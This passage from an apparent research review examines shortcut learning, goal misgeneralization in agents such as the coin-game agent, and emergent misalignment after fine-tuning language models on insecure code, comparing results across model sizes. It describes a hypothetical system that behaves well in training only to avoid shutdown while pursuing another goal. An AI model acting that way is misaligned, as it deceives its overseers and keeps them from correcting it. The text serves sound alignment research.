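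The theorem applies as *d* becomes large, so it gives no exact minimum width for a particular problem. At *d* = 100, (log *d*)⁵ is about 2,000. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same stages in a simulation at *d* = 100 with only 10 units and 10% exceptions, so the pattern may hold well outside the range their proof covers.

Preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns XOR if the share of exceptions stays constant instead of shrinking. It also keeps the shortcut in a separate set of units, much like the grammar models that contained both rules. The outcome could then depend on how long training lasts.

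The kernel analysis by Lim and colleagues, discussed earlier, explains a different advantage, which comes from how common a feature is. Suppose the training inputs form clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another. If cluster *k* contains a share π<sub>*k*</sub> of the data and its centre is at distance 1 from the origin, a linear network trained on squared error gives that cluster's direction a weight of size

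$$\lvert w_k\rvert = \frac{\pi_k}{s + \pi_k},$$

where *s* is the average variance within clusters. The denominator is also that direction's tangent-kernel eigenvalue, and so its learning speed.

Suppose a shortcut cluster has 90% of the data, another cluster with the opposite label has 10%, and *s* is 0.5. The network learns the shortcut direction 2.3 times as fast as the other direction, and the final weights are 0.64 for the shortcut and 0.17 for the other feature. An input that contains both features at full strength gets an output of about 0.48 in favour of the shortcut's label. If *s* were almost zero, both weights would be close to 1 and the two features would cancel.

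The formula does not depend on width. Lim and colleagues point out that it describes the best linear fit to the data, so it is not limited to lazy training. Linear networks of any width that reach this fit must have the same preference. Lim and colleagues also prove that the shortcut can still dominate when training penalizes large margins, which limits how much the margin argument of Sagawa and colleagues can explain.

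Both proofs leave out memorization. LaBonte and Muthukumar draw new examples at every step, and Lim and colleagues treat the data as a continuous distribution. In the experiments where larger models did worse on exceptions or generalized less, the models saw the same examples or facts many times. Size may therefore affect reliance on shortcuts more when data repeat. An experiment could test this by training models across the same range of sizes in two ways, with one pass over fresh data and with many passes over a smaller set.

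### How the learning rate changes reliance on a shortcut

The learning rate had no effect on which rule the two-weight model followed, but it can have a large effect in real networks. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on data with a known shortcut, using a range of learning rates below those that caused divergence or a drastic loss of accuracy. One dataset was Colored MNIST, handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 97.5% of the training images. The team trained most networks until they classified every training image correctly, then tested the networks on images where colour was uninformative.

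Higher learning rates reduced reliance on the shortcut across several datasets and architectures, including a pretrained vision Transformer fine-tuned on CelebA. The choice of rate changed test accuracy by up to about 50 percentage points. This difference was not visible in training accuracy, because the networks fitted the training data at low rates too.

The proposed mechanism is that networks learn the shortcut early in training at any learning rate, so they get the exceptions wrong. A high rate makes their raw outputs grow quickly, which makes them confident in these wrong answers. Because cross-entropy loss penalizes confident errors heavily, the exceptions then start to dominate the gradient.

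Suppose 25 of 1,000 training examples are exceptions to the shortcut, and the model follows the shortcut on all 1,000 with an output of size *k*. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + *e*<sup>−*k*</sup>) on each ordinary example and log(1 + *e*<sup>*k*</sup>) on each exception.

| Output size *k* | Total loss, 975 ordinary examples | Total loss, 25 exceptions | Exceptions' share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
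| 1 | 305 | 33 | 10% |
| 5 | 6.5 | 125 | 95% |

High learning rates therefore act somewhat like the reweighting that Sagawa and colleagues applied by hand, but while the network's features are still forming. Barsbey and colleagues found that networks did better without the shortcut if exceptions to it had accounted for a larger share of the loss at some point in training. This correlation supports the mechanism but doesn't prove it, and they say that a full explanation is still missing.

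Batch size seems to matter too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that smaller batches, which make the gradient noisier, reduced reliance on the shortcut. If a large training run uses bigger batches than the small runs before it, the resulting model could rely more on shortcuts even at the same learning rate.

These effects complicate comparisons between sizes, because a large model that trains at an effectively lower rate than a small one may rely more on a shortcut for that reason alone. Scaling the learning rate properly removes this source of difference, but two networks can still respond differently to the same change in rate. On Colored MNIST, changing the learning rate moved accuracy by about 4 percentage points in a fully connected network, 23 in ResNet-18 and 31 in the larger ResNet-50. Even if all three had the same best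 rate, measuring the effect in the fully connected network would greatly understate it for ResNet-50.

Architecture changed along with size in that comparison, so size may not be the cause, and architecture can affect how shortcuts arise. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, retrained parts of networks on data with and without a shortcut to see how each part contributed. Early layers mostly encoded the shortcut and later layers mostly lost the core features, but the pattern varied considerably with the dataset and the architecture. A cleaner experiment would vary only the width of one architecture under μP and measure reliance on the shortcut across the whole range of learning rates.

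The learning rate with the lowest ordinary loss also may not be the one that least encourages a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in the models it studies, relying less on a spurious feature can raise test loss, because the feature helps on data like the training data. Choosing settings by ordinary loss can therefore favour the shortcut. But avoiding shortcuts doesn't always conflict with ordinary performance. Barsbey and colleagues found that high learning rates also improved accuracy on ordinary image datasets, which they attribute to reduced reliance on hidden shortcuts in those datasets.

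The mechanism that Barsbey and colleagues propose can't operate when the training data contain no exceptions. The original coin game had none, so the agent never made a confident mistake that could have corrected it. A higher learning rate might still change which goal such an agent learns, but only through a different mechanism.

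## Learned goals in agents and language models of different size

In the coin game, the agent stayed competent but pursued the wrong goal. Researchers have defined this failure in several ways, and the definition affects what comparing a small agent with a large one can show.

### When a behaviour counts as pursuing a goal

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ through a level. In one, the agent is trying to maximize some reward function *R*. In the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule *d* for turning observations into moves. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over all the possibilities it covers:

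$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where η is the plausibility of each reward function or rule before anyone sees the path. On this definition, goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment but the first probability is, on average, the higher one.

They checked the definition on a 20 by 20 grid, using paths they constructed to imitate each kind of failure. A path that went efficiently to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. The probability was only about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random unless it crossed a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so they inferred the coin agent's goal from further experiments.

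Shah and colleagues extend the idea to systems that don't learn from rewards, and they add the requirement that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They provisionally define this to mean that a better prompt or a little further training would quickly get the model to do the task well. Without either change, its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one.

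*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines goal misgeneralization more strictly. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviours are optimal for both under every training condition. An agent misgeneralizes if it behaves optimally in training but, in new conditions, behaves optimally for another goal and very badly for the intended one. This is an idealization, since few trained agents are optimal at anything, but it allows a short theorem. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another that diverges substantially from it outside training, a training method that may return any optimal agent may return one with the wrong goal.

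The theorem assumes no inductive bias, so it can't be used to determine which goal is more likely. Shah and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their account shows that training could produce either goal but doesn't predict which. They expect inductive biases to make one much more likely in practice.

Capability also complicates comparisons of size. Suppose a small and a large agent play the coin game with the coin moved off the direct path, with these invented results:

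| | Dies or gets stuck | Runs past the coin to the end | Takes the coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small agent | 40% | 54% | 6% |
| Large agent | 5% | 85.5% | 9.5% |

Both the small and the large agent run past the coin in nine out of ten of the levels they survive, so they have the same preference. The large agent is more competent and survives more levels, which is why goal misgeneralization rises from 54% to 85.5% of all levels. Langosco and colleagues report failures of competence separately from goal misgeneralization, and a comparison across sizes would have to do the same.

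### The coin experiment

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the level. Each agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The actor and critic shared their early layers.

The actor and the critic learned different proxies. The critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. To find out what the actor was heading for, the team built levels whose end wall the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. This is the evidence that the actor learned to "run right" rather than "go to the wall". One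 agent can therefore contain two candidates for its goal, so a small and a large agent could behave alike while their critics differ, or the reverse.

Goal generalization improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. A proxy was more persistent in a maze game, where the agent learned to go to the corner that always held the cheese. The agent still relied on location when training placed the cheese anywhere in a small region around that corner. This changed only when the region was fairly large.

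Shah and colleagues repeated the coin experiment with a different training algorithm and ten seeds. Their agent also ran to the end of the level. It earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it probably hit coins only by accident. Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

### How often training has to separate the goals

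Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how much evidence against a proxy goal an agent needs. They call a level distinguishing if some behaviour that is best for the proxy goal is poor for the true one. If the reward for each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α in average reward. They prove that if training only gets within ε of the best average reward, and α is no larger than ε, training can produce an agent that still pursues the proxy.

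Size could therefore have an effect even when the data are the same. Suppose 1% of levels distinguish the true goal from the proxy, and an agent with the proxy goal earns 0 on them instead of 1. Its average reward is then 0.01 below the best possible. A small model that ends training within 0.02 of the best could have either goal, but a large model that gets within 0.005 can't be ignoring the true goal on all of those levels. If the levels repeat, though, the large model might memorize the exceptions, as the large image classifiers did.

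The experiments used three maze games on 15-by-15 grids. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in most training levels, so collecting as many as possible was a good proxy. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

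With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. With smaller shares, they did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones. The threshold differed about tenfold between similar-looking games, so the 2% that was enough in the coin game is not a general threshold.

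Minimax-regret training needs fewer such levels. Regret is the gap between an agent's reward on a level and the best possible reward there, and an adversary keeps choosing levels where this gap is large. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more and more of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any agent within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best reward in the new situations, however rare those situations were in the original training levels.

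Existing methods only approximate this ideal. In the corner game, every version tested learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which edited levels to create similar ones and used the true best score for each level, was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. When the same method had to estimate the best score from the agent's past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game, because the agent rarely scored well enough on distinguishing levels for the estimates to be accurate.

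The study did not vary network size, so it's unknown whether the 1% and 10% thresholds would rise or fall in larger agents. Shah and colleagues had asked in 2022 for research on how goal misgeneralization changes with scale. Langosco and colleagues cite *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) to support the point that agents pursuing imperfect proxies may fail suddenly as they become more capable. But that paper is about flawed rewards, which are a different problem. An agent that exploits a flawed reward scores higher in training, so training favours the exploit, and a more capable agent may be better at finding it. In the coin game, the reward is correct and both goals earn the same amount, so a more capable agent has no such reason to prefer the proxy.

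### Fine-tuned language models of several sizes

More comparisons across size are available for language models, but their evidence about goals is less direct. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a model more likely to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. Both "write insecure code" and "be harmful" fit such data, but they lead to different answers on questions unrelated to code, so those questions are conflict inputs. A harmful answer to one question is still weak evidence that the model would pursue a harmful aim consistently.

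In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using 5,400 examples and 43 steps. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each (for example, "When my existence is threatened, I would"). Another language model scored the completions from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The effect of the insecure code is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's.

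| Model | Parameters (billions) | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

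Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds. Across all 13 models, the correlation between model size and effect was 0.67. Testing only models below 70 billion parameters would have revealed little cause for concern.

The models in this table differ in more than size. The two Llama models have the same number of parameters, but the effect averages about 1.5 in one and about zero in the other. The two DeepSeek models are also the same size, but the effect is twice as large in one as in the other. Differences in earlier training can therefore matter as much as a large difference in size. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone, or differences between families, could explain the correlation. The rise within the Qwen family, from about 0 to 0.3 to 1.1, is better evidence that size matters, but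 there is only one model at each size.

Tuning is a further confound, because each model had its own learning rate, chosen by rules of thumb. In the same study, cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the effect but kept nearly 98% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code.

Every model trained for nearly the same number of steps, but some trained for longer after mastering the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8, with no significant misalignment yet, and then trained for more than 30 further steps. Llama-3.1-70B had learned only 87% by step 28. Across the runs that developed significant misalignment, models had learned an average of 93% of the task at the last checkpoint without it. If misalignment comes mostly from training past that point, a model that learns the task sooner will show more misalignment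 after a fixed number of steps. Comparing models at equal task performance would separate this effect of learning speed from a difference in what the models tend to learn.

The random seed could change how much of the coding task a model learned before it became less truthful. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base learned the whole task before it became significantly less truthful on a standard test. With the other, it had learned about 6% of the task when its truthfulness fell. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar split between seeds. Two seeds per model are too few to show how common either pattern is at a given size.

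By contrast, all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became more misaligned, and the increase had a correlation of 0.90 with model size. A small model's result would have predicted the direction of the change in a large one, but not its extent. But many of the test sentences are about safety and harm, which bad medical advice also involves, so this is a weaker test of whether narrow training generalizes.

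They also summarize results from other groups, which differ on the effect of size. Chua and colleagues found that after medical fine-tuning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave harmful answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0–9% for the 8-billion version fine-tuned on the same type of data. Dickson and colleagues tested models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger models tended to be less misaligned, though the trend was not statistically significant.

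*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compares the full, mini and nano versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It suggests that susceptibility may depend on size, but after fine-tuning on insecure code, the mini version was the most harmful of the three. A comparison of three commercial models can't separate the effect of size from other differences in how OpenAI trained the models. Together, these studies make an effect of size plausible, at least for some data, but none isolates it.

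### Why forecasts about goals need further premises

Predicting a large agent's goals from a small agent's requires assuming that both learn from similar experience, although each agent's actions affect what it sees. Two of Shah and colleagues' experiments show how this can affect the goals that agents learn.

In one experiment, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and shields protect it by destroying monsters on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present almost throughout. In longer test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not do this because they had experienced situations without monsters. A more capable agent might destroy all the monsters within 25 steps and so gain that experience from the short episodes too. It would then learn a different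 goal from a weaker agent because its skill had changed its training data.

In the other experiment, an agent earns rewards by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first the agent chops so badly that any improvement increases its reward. It then becomes good enough to cut down nearly all the trees, and earns almost no reward for a long time before it learns to chop sustainably. When the researchers changed the game so that trees could die out permanently, the agent wiped them out and could never recover. An agent that learns a little faster or slower could therefore have a quite different history.

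Feedback of this kind can also magnify the small differences between networks of different widths. If each round of training widens the gap between two agents' behaviour by 10%, a gap of 0.1 percentage points grows to about 12 points after 50 rounds, since 1.1<sup>50</sup> is about 117. Keeping the final gap at 0.1 points would require a starting gap 117 times smaller. Both networks would have to be 117 times as wide if the gap shrinks as 1/*n*, or about 14,000 times as wide if it shrinks as 1/√*n*. For a fixed number of rounds, the agents could still converge as width grows, but perhaps only at widths too large to train. Feedback can also correct differences, as it eventually did for the tree-chopping agent when the trees could grow back.

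With fine-tuning, transfer across scale also assumes that the small and large models start out similar. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning predict where misalignment will spread. The closer a test prompt's activations were to the average for the fine-tuning data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If a small and a large model represent the same prompts differently before fine-tuning, identical data could make them misbehave on different questions. Developers could check for this in the large pretrained model without fine-tuning it.

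A larger model may also be able to represent a goal that a smaller one can't. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right in training. The labels fit two goals equally well: saying whether the code is correct, and saying what the engineer would say. These goals lead to different answers on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. A small model that also misses the flaws will call the code correct whichever goal it has, so testing it on such code can't show which goal it learned. If a model can find the flaws, its answer will depend on its goal.

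Some goals also depend on what a model knows about its own situation. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that pursues an undesired goal but behaves well in training because it knows that its developers might otherwise shut it down. A model too small to understand this could not adopt that strategy, whatever the random seed. The absence of a goal in small models may therefore be weak evidence that it is absent in models with abilities the small ones lack.

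### Reasons to expect shared goals

A small agent can still provide evidence about a larger one. When its conditions hold, the convergence theorem also applies to inputs chosen to separate two goals. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning could in principle count as one long training sequence. Even when the conditions don't hold, two models trained on the same data with the same reward share much of what shapes their goals.

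The coin experiment gives this view some support. Langosco and colleagues used a network without memory and a learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. Shah and colleagues used a network with memory, a different algorithm and optimizer, and a learning rate of 10<sup>−4</sup>. Both groups' agents ran to the end of the level. This agreement would be surprising if the learned goal were very sensitive to the details of the network.

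The preference may hold across sizes mainly because it is so strong. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback, and "right" seems much easier to learn than "coin". As in the two-weight model, a strong preference should survive a change of size more easily than a weak one. A choice closer to even would be a better test, because size would have more room to shift the preference in either direction. One example is another of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

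No published study appears to have measured how the learned goal varies with width under μP. A useful experiment would train agents of several widths, with many seeds at each, on ambiguous levels like these. One set would learn from the same fixed recordings of play, and the other would generate its own experience. If width changed the learned goal only in the second set, feedback between the agents and their data would be the likely cause. If it changed the goal in both sets, the cause would have to be the networks themselves or how well the hyperparameters suited each width.
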